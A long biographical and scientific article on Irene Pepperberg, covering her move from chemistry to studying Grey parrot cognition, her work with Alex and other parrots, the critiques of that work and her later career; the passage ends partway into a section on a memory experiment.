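# Irene Pepperberg: from chemistry to the study of parrot intelligence

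## From chemistry at MIT and Harvard to parrots, up to 1977

Irene Pepperberg (born 1949) is an American scientist who studies how parrots think and communicate. She is best known for her thirty years of work with Alex, a Grey parrot (*Psittacus erithacus*), an African species that reproduces human speech with unusual clarity. Alex learned to use English speech sounds for objects, colours, shapes and small numbers, and Pepperberg used those sounds to question him about what he understood. She has continued this research for almost fifty years, first with Alex and later with other Greys as well. Central Square Theater's *Meet the team* lists her as an adjunct research professor at Boston University.

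All of Pepperberg's degrees are in chemistry. She readily admits in her memoir, *Alex & Me* (2008), that she came to animal behaviour with no qualification in psychology or any biological science. She taught herself the field while finishing a doctorate on the electrons of boron compounds.

Pepperberg earned a bachelor's degree in chemistry from MIT in 1969. She then earned a master's in chemistry in 1971 and a doctorate in chemical physics in 1976, both from Harvard, according to the Guggenheim Foundation's fellow profile, *Irene M. Pepperberg*. William Lipscomb advised her thesis, "Molecular orbital studies on boron hydrides", according to Neurotree's academic family tree, *Irene M. Pepperberg, PhD*. Lipscomb won the 1976 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on boron hydrides.

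Boron hydrides, or boranes, are compounds of boron and hydrogen. They have too few electrons for every bond to be of the schoolbook kind, in which two neighbouring atoms share a pair. Lipscomb (1976), in his prize lecture, *The Boranes and Their Relatives*, recalled how X-ray studies of their structure had led to a different theory of bonding. In a molecular orbital study, the chemist calculates how the electrons spread over the whole molecule and how much energy the molecule has in different arrangements of its atoms, then compares the arrangements to see which are stable and which route a reaction is likely to take. Pepperberg, Halgren and Lipscomb (1976), in *A molecular orbital study of the role of borane(5)*, applied this method to the reaction of the tetrahydroborate ion (one boron atom, four hydrogens) with water, and to the role of a molecule with a fifth hydrogen in that reaction.

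Work of this kind depended on computers, which filled rooms in the early 1970s. In the Association for Psychological Science interview *Talking With Birds*, Pepperberg said that the research took seven years, and that even then she expected better machines to cut such a job to perhaps seven weeks. She found this very frustrating and saw no future in the work.

### Leaving chemistry

The department gave her another reason to leave. Pepperberg told the Association for Psychological Science that Harvard let its women doctoral students know it would never hire a woman to the faculty, because women were not good enough. She was recalling this decades later and does not say who delivered the message. In *That Damn Bird*, Pepperberg (2003) described her general feeling more mildly, saying that she was good at chemistry but not happy in it.

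Television turned Pepperberg towards parrots. Nova, a science documentary series on American public television, began in 1974, and its early programmes covered chimpanzees that used sign language, communication with dolphins, and why birds sing. (Brandeis University's *Alex the African Grey parrot* (2007), an obituary of the bird, puts this in 1973, but Pepperberg dates it to 1974.) The birdsong programme, which mattered most, included an interview with Peter Marler. As a graduate student collecting biological samples, Marler had noticed that chaffinches sang in different dialects in different places, and he had then given up chemistry for birdsong. Pepperberg concluded that a chemist could make such a move, and that nobody was studying birds in the way that others were studying apes.

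Her father had bought her a parakeet when she was a child living above a store with no other children to play with, she told The Brandeis Hoot in *Famous animal behavior study lives on at Brandeis*. Her parakeets learned to say words and phrases in context. But she had not connected this with science or known that psychologists were building a field called animal cognition, she said in *Bird Brains*, a 2008 interview with Scientific American.

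Pepperberg went to Harvard's Museum of Comparative Zoology and asked to transfer into its programme. The zoologists could not take her, but they said she could attend any courses she liked, as long as nobody there had to grade her papers. They also advised her to finish the chemistry doctorate, which they called a "union card". The psychology department gave much the same reply. For the rest of her time as a student, she put in 40 hours a week on the doctorate and another 40 on reading, lectures and seminars in biology, psychology, child language and a little anthropology. The timing was good, since research on how children acquire language was quite new.

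### What scientists believed about animals and language

Earlier researchers had tried to teach chimpanzees to speak aloud, with almost no success, and in the late 1960s several groups turned to other means. Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught signs from American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Washoe, and published their first major report in 1969. David Premack used plastic chips that stood for words. Duane Rumbaugh's group gave a chimpanzee named Lana a computer keyboard with symbols on the keys. According to a later review, *Nonhuman and Nonhuman-Human Communication*, these projects used symbols to study the animal mind, on the shared premise that training could not create an ability from nothing. An animal that learned to use symbols must therefore already have had some mental groundwork for them.

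Pepperberg (2021) recounts in *A Review of the Model/Rival (M/R) Technique for Training Interspecies Communication* that researchers chose to study either close relatives of humans, such as the great apes, or animals with large brains for their body size, such as dolphins. Parrots met neither criterion. Their line separated from the human one some 300 million years ago, and their brains are about the size of a shelled walnut. In his introduction to Pepperberg's 2003 piece, the primate researcher Marc Hauser described the assumption she faced, that only a big primate brain could handle reference, syntax and abstract ideas.

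Two further beliefs counted against birds in particular. The first was based on pigeons. Few laboratories studied any other bird, and nearly all of them used operant conditioning, in which an animal learns to perform an action because a reward follows it. Pepperberg told Scientific American that pigeons did worse than rats and monkeys on these tests, and that scientists extended the result to birds in general. The second belief was based on anatomy. Mammals do much of their thinking with the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, and birds seemed not to have one. Papers began to appear only around 2005 showing that birds have a region that looks quite unlike a cortex but functions like one.

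The anatomical argument was wrong but reasonable given the evidence at the time. The argument from pigeons was weaker, because contrary results had already been published. In the 1940s and 1950s, Otto Koehler and Paul Lögler at the University of Freiburg had found that some parrots, after seeing a set of stimuli such as eight flashes of light, could pick out a set of the same number of quite different things, such as eight blobs of clay. Pepperberg (1998), in *Talking with Alex*, took this as evidence that the birds represented quantity itself, since flashes and clay have nothing else in common. Studies of songbirds had also found parallels between how young birds learn to sing and how children learn to speak.

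The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey had proposed that primates owe their intelligence to life in complicated social groups, where an individual must keep track of many others. Grey parrots live in large flocks and live for decades, so Pepperberg reasoned that, if Humphrey was right, the same pressures might have acted on them. This gave her another reason to study parrots, but it could not show what they would understand.

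### Clever Hans and the problem of cues

Anyone who claimed that an animal understood people had to contend with the case of Hans, a horse that a retired schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst investigated and reported in 1907 that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer or stood where the horse could not see him. Questioners tensed slightly as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it, and he had learned to stop when they relaxed. The questioners did not know they were giving a signal, and von Osten was not a fraud. Psychologists now use the term "Clever Hans effect" for any case in which an animal appears to solve a problem but is actually responding to people's cues.

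The standard laboratory set-up of the 1970s offered some protection because it kept people at a distance. The experimenter put the animal in a box, controlled what it saw and recorded what it did. Researchers also kept the animals at about 80 per cent of normal body weight so that they would be hungry enough to work for food. The method was based on behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained what animals do by rewards and stimuli and largely avoided talk of thought. Pepperberg considered this set-up "completely crazy" for her purpose. She argued that communication is social, so an animal alone in a box is in the worst possible place to learn it.

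Both sides were partly right, because a person in the room makes both social learning and cueing possible. Speech reduces the risk of cueing somewhat. Hans needed only a signal to stop, whereas a bird that must choose its answer from every sound it knows needs far more information than a change of posture is likely to carry. Pepperberg lists this among the advantages of testing animals through a shared code. Cueing is still possible, though, since a bird could see from a trainer's face that its first answer was wrong.

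### Mowrer, Todt and the teaching of parrots

Parrots were known to talk, but nobody had shown that a parrot could use a sound to stand for something. Pepperberg calls a sound used in this way a "label", whether it is for an object, a colour, a shape, a material or a number. She chose a term that leaves open whether the bird has words in the full human sense, and she has always denied that her parrots have language. Speech made up of such labels is "referential". A parrot that says "key" for keys of any colour, and for nothing else, is using a label. By contrast, Alex used to tell Pepperberg at the end of the day that he was going to eat dinner and would see her tomorrow, and she thought this was probably simple mimicry.

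An animal that reliably links a sound to a thing may still not be using the sound to refer to it. Pepperberg follows the anthropologist Terrence Deacon in distinguishing association from reference. If an animal learns that pressing a green button brings food and pressing a red one does not, it has associated green with food in that one situation. For an English speaker, "green" represents a colour wherever it appears, whether in grass or on the skin of an imaginary alien. To show that an animal has learned more than an association, an experimenter has to test the label outside the setting in which the animal learned it.

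The psychologist Orval Hobart Mowrer had tried to teach parrots referential speech at the University of Illinois, using food as the reward. A parrot might learn to say "hello" for a treat when its trainer appeared. The bird then said "hello" at other times too, hoping for another treat, and eventually stopped when none came. A few of Mowrer's parrots picked up some phrases, but most learned nothing.

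Researchers who got such results attributed them to the birds' brains, but Pepperberg blamed the method. If a hungry bird gets a nut for saying "hello", and would get the same nut for naming a key or a piece of wood, then every sound it learns means much the same thing, a request for food. Nothing in the procedure ties a particular label to a particular object. This explanation fits the way "hello" spread and then died out in Mowrer's birds, but testing it required training a parrot differently.

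In 1975 she came across a paper by Dietmar Todt, an ethologist (a biologist who studies animal behaviour) then at Freiburg, who had trained parrots differently. It appeared in a German journal that was obscure to her. Todt was interested in the duets that Grey parrots sing, in which two birds take turns. He taught his Greys with two people: a trainer, and a second person who answered the trainer's questions. Todt's method is called "model/rival" because the second person was both a model for the bird to copy and its rival for the trainer's attention. The trainer would ask, "What is your name?" and the model would reply, "My name is Lora." The parrots usually picked up new phrases within three to six days, and nearly always within a month.

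This was a striking success compared with Mowrer's results, but Todt had set himself an easier task. His phrases resembled conversation, but a bird that answered "My name is Lora" had learned which sound followed which, and the procedure could not show whether it understood either one. The people also kept to fixed roles, and each parrot ended up talking only to its own trainer. The work did show that Greys learn human speech quickly from people who talk to each other in front of them. Pepperberg thought Todt's approach was sound but incomplete, and planned a version in which the two people swapped roles and the bird received the object it had named.

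### The purchase of Alex

Accounts disagree about whether Pepperberg finished her doctorate before she bought Alex. Audubon's *How Irene Pepperberg Revolutionized Our Understanding of Bird Intelligence* says she bought him in 1977 while still a doctoral student at Harvard. That cannot be right if the degree dates from 1976, and Brandeis University says she finished the thesis first. Her memoir, the fullest account, draws on a journal she began when Alex arrived and places her at Purdue University in Indiana from the start of 1977. Early that year, months before she had a parrot, she sent a grant proposal to the National Institute of Mental Health. Alex was using a recognisable label by 1 July, within a few weeks of his first training session, so she must have bought him in late spring or early summer.

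The reviewers' rejection is dated 19 August, when Alex was already at work. This dated account is more reliable than Pepperberg's stage version of *Alex & Me* for the storytelling organisation The Moth, which makes a better story by putting the rejection first and having her buy a parrot in defiance of it.

Pepperberg wanted a Grey parrot because the species speaks so clearly and because she could build on the German work on number. She went to a pet shop in Chicago and asked the owner to choose one of his Greys at random, so that nobody could say she had picked an especially bright one. This was a sensible way to rule out selection by the experimenter, but a single bird chosen at random may still be unusual. The parrot he picked was about a year old, had clipped wings and had spent many months in the shop. She named him Alex, after the project, the Avian Learning EXperiment.

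## The work with Alex at Purdue, Northwestern and Arizona, 1977 to 1999

### Purdue and the first grants

Pepperberg began training Alex in June 1977 without a grant. The reviewers who rejected her first proposal that August did not believe a bird could do what she described, and Pepperberg later said their comments amounted to asking what she was smoking. She continued with help from undergraduate volunteers and her friends' high-school children. Once Alex could label objects, she took the results to the National Science Foundation, which gave her a very small grant. She was a research associate at Purdue, a post without tenure, from 1979 to 1984.

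When the grant came up for renewal, the reviewers accepted the labels but asked whether parrots understood categories. Pepperberg and her students then showed that Alex could answer both "What colour?" and "What shape?" about the same object. Critics next objected that parrots, unlike David Premack's chimpanzees, had no concepts of "same" and "different", and later that animals had no concept of absence. This account is Pepperberg's own and rather neat, but the publication dates support it: labels in 1981, categories in 1983, same and different in 1987, absence in 1988.

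It was a bad time to seek funding for research on communicating with animals. In 1980 Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, concluded that Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee he had taught to sign, was signing to get rewards, without understanding. Fraser writes in *'Wanna Nut!'* that in the backlash that followed, funding for ape-language projects became scarce and journals began to refuse papers on the subject. A parrot, however, cost much less to keep than an ape.

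### How a training session worked

Pepperberg combined Todt's model/rival method with social modelling theory. Albert Bandura and other psychologists had developed the theory to explain how people learn from watching others, for instance how someone afraid of snakes learns to handle one. According to the theory, the more a learner resists a new behaviour, the more closely the demonstration must fit the learner's level and the more clearly it must show what the behaviour is useful for. Pepperberg assumed that a parrot would strongly resist using another species' sounds to mean something.

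Suppose the label is "key". The trainers first make sure that the bird likes keys. Alex used them to scratch himself. Two people, a trainer and a model, then handle a key in front of the bird. The trainer holds it up and asks, "What's here?" The model answers "key", and the trainer praises the model and hands over the key. In another round the model deliberately gives a garbled answer, like those the bird has been giving. The trainer scolds the model, hides the key for a moment and asks for a clearer answer. Later the two swap roles.

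The bird gets turns too. At first any sound roughly like "key" earns it the key, and the trainers expect more as its pronunciation improves. If it stops paying attention, they threaten to leave, which usually makes it call them back. A parrot needs about 20 such sessions to say a new label clearly.

In Pepperberg's version, unlike Todt's, the label refers to something, so a bird that says "key" gets a key and never a nut. Because the two people swapped roles, her parrots would answer anyone and learned to ask questions. The deliberate mistakes showed the bird what happens after a wrong answer.

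Because the object itself was the reward, "key" could mean either "that is a key" or "give me the key", so the trainers taught Alex to say "I want" before a request. He could then name something that bored him, toss it aside and ask for something better. He seems to have meant these requests. In one check, about 75 per cent of the time he wanted the thing he had asked for, and he usually refused substitutes with "no".

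### Northwestern: "What's same?" and "What's different?"

In 1984 Pepperberg moved to Northwestern University, near Chicago, where she was a visiting assistant professor until she left for Arizona in 1991. The tests for her best-known experiment from these years began before the move, in February 1984, and ended in April 1986. The National Science Foundation and the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation funded the experiment.

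The experiment was a reply to Premack. He held that to show an understanding of sameness, an animal must recognise that two things share one particular attribute, such as colour, and use a symbol for that relation with objects it has never seen. Picking out the object that matches a sample, which many animals can learn to do, did not meet this standard. He thought probably only primates could meet it. Pigeons in other laboratories had partly succeeded, but they transferred what they had learned to new objects much less well than monkeys did.

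Pepperberg (1987), in *Acquisition of the same/different concept by an African Grey parrot (Psittacus erithacus)*, described a task in which Alex saw two objects and heard either "What's same?" or "What's different?" He had to answer "colour", "shape" or "mah-mah", his version of "matter", meaning material. He took four months to learn to use "colour" and "shape" as separate labels, and nine months to learn "mah-mah". The trainers taught him the task using only red, green and blue triangles and squares made of wood or rawhide.

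In one test, Alex saw a yellow paper triangle and a blue wooden triangle and was asked, "What's same?" He had to compare their colour, material and shape. Only the shapes matched, so the right answer was "shape". "Three-corner", his label for a triangle, would have been wrong. He could not have memorised an answer for the yellow triangle, because next to a yellow wooden square the right answer would have been "colour". He could not have memorised an answer for each pair either, because there were about 70 objects to combine and the students repeated a pair only if he got it wrong.

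Alex could still have scored well by ignoring the question and naming whichever attribute was the odd one out, because "What's same?" normally came with two objects that matched in just one respect, and "What's different?" with two that differed in just one. To check this, the students sometimes asked the other question. For the two triangles, which matched only in shape, "What's different?" had two right answers, "colour" and "mah-mah", but a bird naming the odd one out would wrongly say "shape".

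| Test | Right on the first answer | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs of familiar kinds of object | 69 of 99 (69.7%) | 33 (one in three) |
| Pairs with unfamiliar objects or combinations | 79 of 96 (82.3%) | 32 (one in three) |
| Checks with two right answers | 49 of 55 (89.1%) | about 37 (two in three) |

The last row is the most informative because Alex got 49 answers right, when guessing would have given him about 37 and ignoring the question would have given him none.

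Animals usually do worse with unfamiliar objects, but Alex did slightly better. Pepperberg suggested that he paid more attention to them because he got to keep the objects for a while, and new ones were more fun to chew. If he had simply memorised his answers, he would have done worse with new objects.

She later joked that Alex had done Premack's task "backwards and in heels", since the chimpanzees had only to indicate whether two things were the same or different. Alex's task was harder in that respect, but the chimpanzees had to produce the symbols for "same" and "different", while Alex had only to understand those words in a question.

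### The study of absence

Alex had something to name in all of these trials. Pepperberg (1988), in *Comprehension of "absence" by an African Grey parrot*, added pairs that were identical and pairs that had nothing in common. If the students showed him two identical objects and asked "What's different?", the right answer was "none". He was right 80.9 to 83.9 per cent of the time with familiar objects and 72.5 to 78.4 per cent with unfamiliar ones. Guessing among four answers would have given about 25 per cent.

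The label "none" does not describe anything visible, so Alex had to check colour, shape and material and find that no answer applied. A later episode suggests that he had learned more than a rule for this one task. Pepperberg had taught him to answer "What colour bigger?" about two objects of different sizes, but nobody had taught him to use "none" for size. The first time a trainer asked the question about two objects of equal size, Alex asked "What's same?" and then answered "none", as Pepperberg recounts in her 2021 review of the training method.

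### Arizona: taking the training apart

In 1991 the University of Arizona made Pepperberg a tenured associate professor in its department of ecology and evolutionary biology. By then she had worked with Alex for about fourteen years. In Tucson she also began to work with young parrots, which let her find out which parts of the model/rival technique mattered. Alex was a poor subject for this, because a change in his routine might by itself have stopped him from learning.

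In *Vocal Learning in Grey Parrots (Psittacus erithacus)*, Pepperberg (1994) compared three ways of teaching labels to two grey parrots, Alo and Kyaaro. For each bird, she used live trainers for two labels, videotapes of Alex's training sessions for another two, and only the soundtrack for two more. Each bird watched or listened to the tapes by itself. Training lasted eleven months, with two sessions a day, five days a week.

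Neither bird said any label from the tapes, and each scored 0 out of 20 on every taped label. Alo scored 34 out of 40 on both of her live labels. Kyaaro, who had trouble paying attention, needed seven more months, but then scored 34 and 35 out of 40. Difficulty in saying the taped labels can't explain the failures, because Alo learned "cork" and Kyaaro learned "nail" from live trainers, and each failed to learn the other's label from video.

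The old television screens were a possible flaw, since a parrot may see their picture as a series of flashing stills. Pepperberg's group later repeated one version of the video training on a screen without this flicker, and the birds still did not learn. Other experiments, some of them after 1999, removed or weakened different parts of the method:

| What the bird got | Bird | Result |
|---|---|---|
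| A trainer with her back turned, talking about an object within the bird's reach | Alo, Kyaaro | No labels |
| Video, with a person who named the object on screen and would hand it over | Kyaaro, Griffin | Some attempts, no usable labels |
| One live trainer and no model | Griffin | Nothing in 50 sessions, then rapid learning with a model |
| Alex as the model, with no exchange of roles | Griffin | Two labels, in about twice the usual number of sessions |
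| Two live trainers, but sounds with no meaning | Alex | Recitation by rote |

In the most interesting experiment, which had no model, the trainer showed Griffin an object, named it and asked him about it. The trainer would have given him the object if he had tried to say its label, but he did not try once in 50 sessions. When a second person joined as the model, he said the labels after two or three sessions instead of the usual 20 or so. Pepperberg concluded in *Lessons from Cognitive Ethology* that he had already learned the label without knowing what to do with it. This is the natural interpretation, though it is based on one bird.

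In October 1988, at Northwestern, the trainers began teaching Alex to recite a string of eight sounds adapted from Korean numbers, "il ee bam ba oo yuk chil gal", with no objects to count. He preened and ignored them until they added a sheet of paper with the numerals 1 to 8 on it. After about nine months he could recite the string, with "nuk" for "yuk", and got it right in 16 of 20 tests. But when the trainers showed him objects and said "Say number", he usually recited all eight sounds however many objects there were, instead of stopping at "bam" for three, for example. He went on doing so after the trainers had matched the string to sets of eight objects for him.

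Pepperberg's results show that a live person and a visible use for the sound made a very large difference to these birds. She went further than her results in concluding that every component is necessary and that only the full combination is sufficient. Griffin learned from Alex without any exchange of roles, though more slowly, and nobody tested what happens when the model never makes a mistake. Kyaaro also picked up "Want tickle" from ordinary contact with people and used it at the right moments, though no test could establish whether he meant it.

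### The critics and the replies

Pepperberg expected people to suspect the Clever Hans effect, so she designed her tests to guard against it. A student who had never trained Alex on the topic held up the objects and asked questions that another student had chosen and shuffled in advance. Questions about same and different came only one or two at a time among questions on other subjects, so Alex could not settle into a narrow set of answers. Pepperberg sat in a corner with her back to him and repeated aloud what she heard.

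Fraser quotes a session in which the student held up a red wooden triangle and Alex said "cor-er wood". Pepperberg, facing the wall, reported "corner wood". The student told him to talk clearly, and he said "three-corner wood". Pepperberg could not see the object, so she could not hear the right answer in a mumble just because she expected it. As a further check on her hearing, people who did not know the context later transcribed recordings, and their transcripts agreed with the original judgements 98.2 per cent of the time.

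Despite these precautions, the student who asked the question could see the objects and so knew the answer. Pepperberg acknowledged that this was not a formal blind test, but she had some evidence that Alex was not reading the students' faces. In about one trial in 20, especially around exam time, a tired student scolded him for a right answer. He would then repeat it, although the procedure encouraged him to change his answer after a scolding. Pepperberg also asked people who did not know his private labels, such as "rock corn" for dried corn, to question him about five objects. He got four right at the first attempt.

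Five objects is a small sample. However, the questioner's facial expression could hardly have prompted Alex to say "shape", and the first-answer scores exclude anything he learned from his mistakes. Cueing seems an unlikely explanation for results this far above chance, but a test in which the questioner could not see the objects would have been better evidence.

Terrace objected on other grounds. Smith (1999), in *A Thinking Bird, or Just Another Birdbrain?*, reported that Terrace called Alex's behavior "a rote response" and "a complex discriminative performance". Terrace thought that Alex was a smart bird but was thinking only "minimally", because something in front of Alex always guided his response, and Terrace believed that thought requires handling information that is not in view. He added that Alex would seem less impressive if he did not sound human, and that Alex's words were not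 language.

Pepperberg and Terrace did not disagree about language, since she did not claim that Alex had it. If "rote" means memorised answers, the same/different results refute Terrace. The Korean numbers also count against him, because they show that Alex's rote speech was slow to learn and stayed the same whatever was in front of him. Terrace's point about things out of view is harder to answer, because the objects were always present in the same/different tests. Pepperberg told Smith that Alex would say "yellow" if asked the colour of corn when there was no corn around. This is the right kind of evidence, but a bird could also give that answer after learning only that the sound "yellow" goes with the sound "corn".

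The psychologist Euan Macphail had made a broader version of the objection in 1987, arguing that animals trained to use symbols had learned only simple associations. Pepperberg (2020), in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, replied that Alex could answer questions about an object he had never seen, which required him to work out whether the question was about colour, shape or material and then choose from the right group of labels. But she also accepted that whether everything reduces to associations depends on one's theoretical framework, so scores on a same/different task cannot settle the question.

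Nearly all the striking results came from one bird. One bird is enough to refute the claim that only primates can do something, which was all Pepperberg needed against Premack, but it is not enough to show what Grey parrots can usually do. The younger birds had confirmed that other Greys could learn labels, which is a much smaller feat. When Smith visited in 1999, Pepperberg held up a purple plastic S and asked Griffin, then four years old, what sound it was. Alex called out "Sss" from across the room. Griffin said "wool". Alex had been trained for more than twenty years, so nobody could say how much of the gap between them was due to talent.

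### *The Alex Studies*

Harvard University Press published Pepperberg's account of the whole project, *The Alex Studies* (Pepperberg, 1999), in January 2000 with a 1999 copyright date. The 434-page book, written for specialists, covers the training method and the experiments, with transcripts of sessions and many tables. Its central claim is that a parrot can mean what it says. Pepperberg describes what Alex does as complicated two-way communication rather than language.

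Pepperberg is bolder about "banerry", the word Alex insisted on using for an apple. She suggests that he deliberately coined it, and it may combine "banana" and "cherry". One odd word is weak evidence of intention. She ends the book hoping that the research will improve the lives of captive parrots and help protect wild ones.

Reviews of the book were mostly favorable. Edward Kako recommended it to readers from researchers to advanced undergraduates in a *Science* review that World of Books quotes. Fraser thought it had shown conclusively that parrots can use labels and number concepts and understand sameness and difference.

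The review most relevant to Terrace's objection came from behaviour analysts, who work in the tradition of B. F. Skinner that Pepperberg had rejected in the 1970s. In *A behavioral look at the training of Alex*, Hesse and Potter redescribed most of her experiments in Skinner's terms. They concluded that Alex had a working repertoire of "tacts", utterances prompted by the thing they name (such as "key" at the sight of a key), and "mands", which are requests (such as "want a nut"). They thus accepted that Alex's speech was functional, but described it without needing the concepts that Pepperberg credited him with.

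## The MIT Media Lab, Brandeis, Harvard and Boston University, 1999 to 2026

By the time *The Alex Studies* came out in January 2000, Pepperberg had left Tucson for the MIT Media Lab in Cambridge, Massachusetts. She went as a visitor to the lab, where researchers try out new uses for computers. Her tenured post at Arizona ended in 2000, and none of her later posts came with tenure. Pepperberg (2026), in *Inside Dr. Pepperberg's Lab*, a column on the website of the bird-food maker Lafeber, called the Arizona department "not the best fit" for research on how birds think.

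| Years | Institution | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2000 | MIT Media Lab | Visiting associate professor |
| 2001–2002 | MIT Media Lab | Researcher |
| 2002–2013 | Brandeis University | Adjunct associate professor |
| 2004–2005 | Radcliffe Institute, Harvard | Fellow |
| From 2005 | Harvard, psychology department | Research associate and lecturer |
| Current | Boston University | Adjunct research professor |
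| Current | Hunter College, New York | Affiliate in animal behaviour and conservation |

Some of the dates overlap because Pepperberg's title and her birds were not always at the same university. She had a Harvard title from 2005, but the parrots lived at Brandeis, in nearby Waltham, until she moved the laboratory to Harvard in 2013 (Harvard Gazette, *Polly want a vocabulary*, 2013).

The end of the Harvard post is harder to date, because she may have kept her title after the laboratory left. Harvard still listed her as a research associate and lecturer when she won the Comparative Cognition Society's research award for 2020. The COVID pandemic then forced the laboratory out in a hurry that year, and the birds never went back.

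The Media Lab paid Pepperberg until it ran short of money, and the Radcliffe Institute supported her for a year. The other posts seem to have brought her little or no research money. In a 2006 interview, when she had titles at Brandeis and Harvard, she said her own charity was her only source of funding. In a later *Inside Dr. Pepperberg's Lab* column, she thanked colleagues who had made space for her "when the formal establishment would not" and so given her access to students, libraries and seminars.

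### A web browser for a parrot

At the Media Lab, Pepperberg worked on computer systems to keep captive animals occupied. Wild parrots have to find food, avoid predators and deal with a flock, but a pet parrot may spend the whole day alone with its food provided. Her group built InterPet Explorer, a modified web browser that offered Alex four choices: video, music, pictures and a game still in development. Each choice led to four more, such as rock, country, classical and jazz under music.

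Alex used the browser for about an hour each morning before anyone came in. After a while he seemed to lose interest, and the students worried that the system had failed. Pepperberg asked them how often they changed the content, and they did not know what she meant. She asked how often they would want to hear the same Vivaldi concerto. The students replaced the music clips with four internet radio channels, so each choice played something different every time, and Alex's interest returned.

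Alex could evidently work the browser, and he had grown tired of what was on it. This observation of one bird was not a controlled test, but it is a useful warning to designers of such systems that an animal may stop using a device because it has heard everything on it. Two colleagues, Ben Resner and Bruce Blumberg, built a related system, Rover@Home, which let people play with their dogs over the internet from work. Pepperberg hoped for a larger programme that would also serve zoos and research animals, but it never happened.

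One of the best-known stories about Alex also comes from the Media Lab. Pepperberg was teaching him the sounds of coloured refrigerator letters to find out whether he understood that labels are made of smaller sounds. During a demonstration for corporate sponsors, he kept answering correctly and asking for a nut, and she kept telling him to wait. Finally he said, "Want a nut. Nnn, uh, tuh." She took this to mean that he had moved ahead of the lesson and begun to break up words by himself, but she acknowledged that she needed more solid data than this anecdote.

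Pepperberg's job at the Media Lab ended abruptly. Alex and Griffin spent several months at a friend's home, and a third Grey, Arthur, stayed with a friend in New York until she found space for all three at Brandeis.

### The Alex Foundation

Pepperberg started the Alex Foundation, the charity that kept the research going, and is still its president. The foundation funds research on how parrots think and communicate, and uses the findings to promote responsible ownership, conservation in the wild and better veterinary care. It raises money from donations, a gift shop and online shopping schemes that pass on a share of what supporters spend.

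The sums are small for a laboratory. According to the charity database Cause IQ, the foundation received $307,292 in grants and contributions in 2022 and paid Pepperberg nothing as president. The database also lists a $200,000 grant from a Fidelity fund through which private donors give to charity. If that grant was also made in 2022, almost two-thirds of the year's total came through the Fidelity fund.

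Pepperberg told Scientific American in 2008 that large grants for research on bird cognition were going to Britain and the rest of Europe, and that very little money was available in the United States. She has since said that donors are now the laboratory's only source of funding. The shortage of money is one reason many of her later experiments used only one bird.

### "None" and the absence of a number

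Alex could already look at a tray of mixed objects and say how many blue blocks were on it, but this did not prove that he understood the number labels. Young children go through a stage when they can say how many things are in a set but cannot take a given number of marbles from a heap.

Pepperberg and Gordon (2005), in *Number comprehension by a grey parrot (Psittacus erithacus), including a zero-like concept*, therefore reversed the question. For example, they showed Alex four blocks of one colour, five of another and six of a third, and asked, "What colour five?" On other trials he saw two keys, four corks and six sticks, and had to name the object that matched the number. He had no training on this kind of question. He was right more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent expected from picking one of the three sets at random. The amount of material and the outline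 of the sets made no difference to his accuracy, so he was not choosing the set that looked biggest.

Alex did well on the first dozen or so trials and then stopped cooperating. He turned his back, threw the objects on the floor or gave every answer except the right one. One day Pepperberg showed him sets of three, four and six blocks and asked, "What color three?" He answered "five" several times, although there was no set of five. When she finally asked in frustration, "OK, what color five?", he said "none".

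Alex knew "none" from the same/different tests, but nobody had taught him to use it for a missing number. Pepperberg and Gordon then ran more trials, in which he consistently used "none" for a quantity absent from the tray. Pepperberg also believes that Alex manipulated her into asking the question he wanted to answer. This is much less certain, because he was giving many wrong answers at the time and "five" may have been another.

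Pepperberg told Live Science's *No Birdbrain, Parrot Grasps Concept of Zero* that Alex's concept was "zero-like" and not identical to the human one, though the press reported that a parrot had grasped zero. In *Grey parrot (Psittacus erithacus) numerical abilities*, Pepperberg (2006) next tested him on addition by showing him two collections in turn and asking for the total. He added small quantities about as well as young children and nonhuman primates, but she also found limits to how far his "none" matched zero. There is good evidence that Alex could recognise that a set was missing, but not that he could do the harder task of treating zero as a number that can be added to others.

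### Alex's death and *Alex & Me*

Alex died on 6 September 2007, aged 31. Grey parrots can live for 60 years or more in captivity, and he had seemed well that evening. Pepperberg told him that she loved him and would see him the next day, and he answered, "You'll be in tomorrow," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Alex, a parrot with the gift of gab, dies*. This was their usual goodnight routine. Pepperberg thought such speech was probably mimicry, so it is weak evidence of what he understood. The first examination found no cause of death. A later pathology report pointed to disease of the arteries, which had probably caused a heart attack, a stroke or a fatal disturbance of the heartbeat.

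*The Economist* gave Alex its obituary page, *The New York Times* also ran an obituary, and museums asked for his remains. Pepperberg had always tried to treat her parrots as colleagues, because a researcher who badly wants a bird to succeed may read too much into its answers or give it cues. She told the Association for Psychological Science that the shock of Alex's death made her realise their relationship had been much stronger than one between colleagues.

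Pepperberg's 2008 memoir, *Alex & Me*, centres on her relationship with Alex. She wrote it for general readers, unlike *The Alex Studies*, and it also covers her precarious jobs and the journals and scientists that dismissed her results. It is the better source for the project's history, but claims about what Alex understood have to rest on the papers. The memoir became a *New York Times* bestseller and won a Christopher Award in 2009. Alex's story was later the subject of the documentary *Life with Alex* and Laura Maria Censabella's play *Beyond Words*, which opened in 2024.

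### Griffin's bottle caps

Griffin became the main subject after Alex's death, but he had already produced a surprising result. The psychologist Patricia Greenfield had noticed that children start stacking cups by size at about the time they start combining words, and that chimpanzees trained to use symbols show the same pattern. She proposed that a single brain region, Broca's area, at first controls both skills, and that this link is unique to primates. Then a student sorting the laboratory's recycling saw Griffin putting small bottle caps inside larger ones, at a time when he was also combining words, as in "want walnut".

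In June, Pepperberg's group gave him more caps and lids and began training him on three-label phrases such as "two-corner wood". For months he rarely went beyond two caps or two labels. The following February, within ten days, he began to combine three objects and three labels. Each made up about 6 to 10 per cent of his combinations. He used 14 different three-label phrases, of which the trainers had taught him only one.

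Parrots have no Broca's area, so the pattern cannot depend on that part of the primate brain. The timing is striking, but with one bird it could be a coincidence.

### The shell game

At Harvard, Pepperberg worked with vision scientists and with Susan Carey, a psychologist who studies how children's concepts develop. The best-known experiment from these years tested the ability to update memory of hidden objects. In *Age and Species Comparisons of Visual Mental Manipulation Ability*, Pailian, Carey and colleagues (2020) compared Griffin with 21 adults and 21 children aged six to eight.

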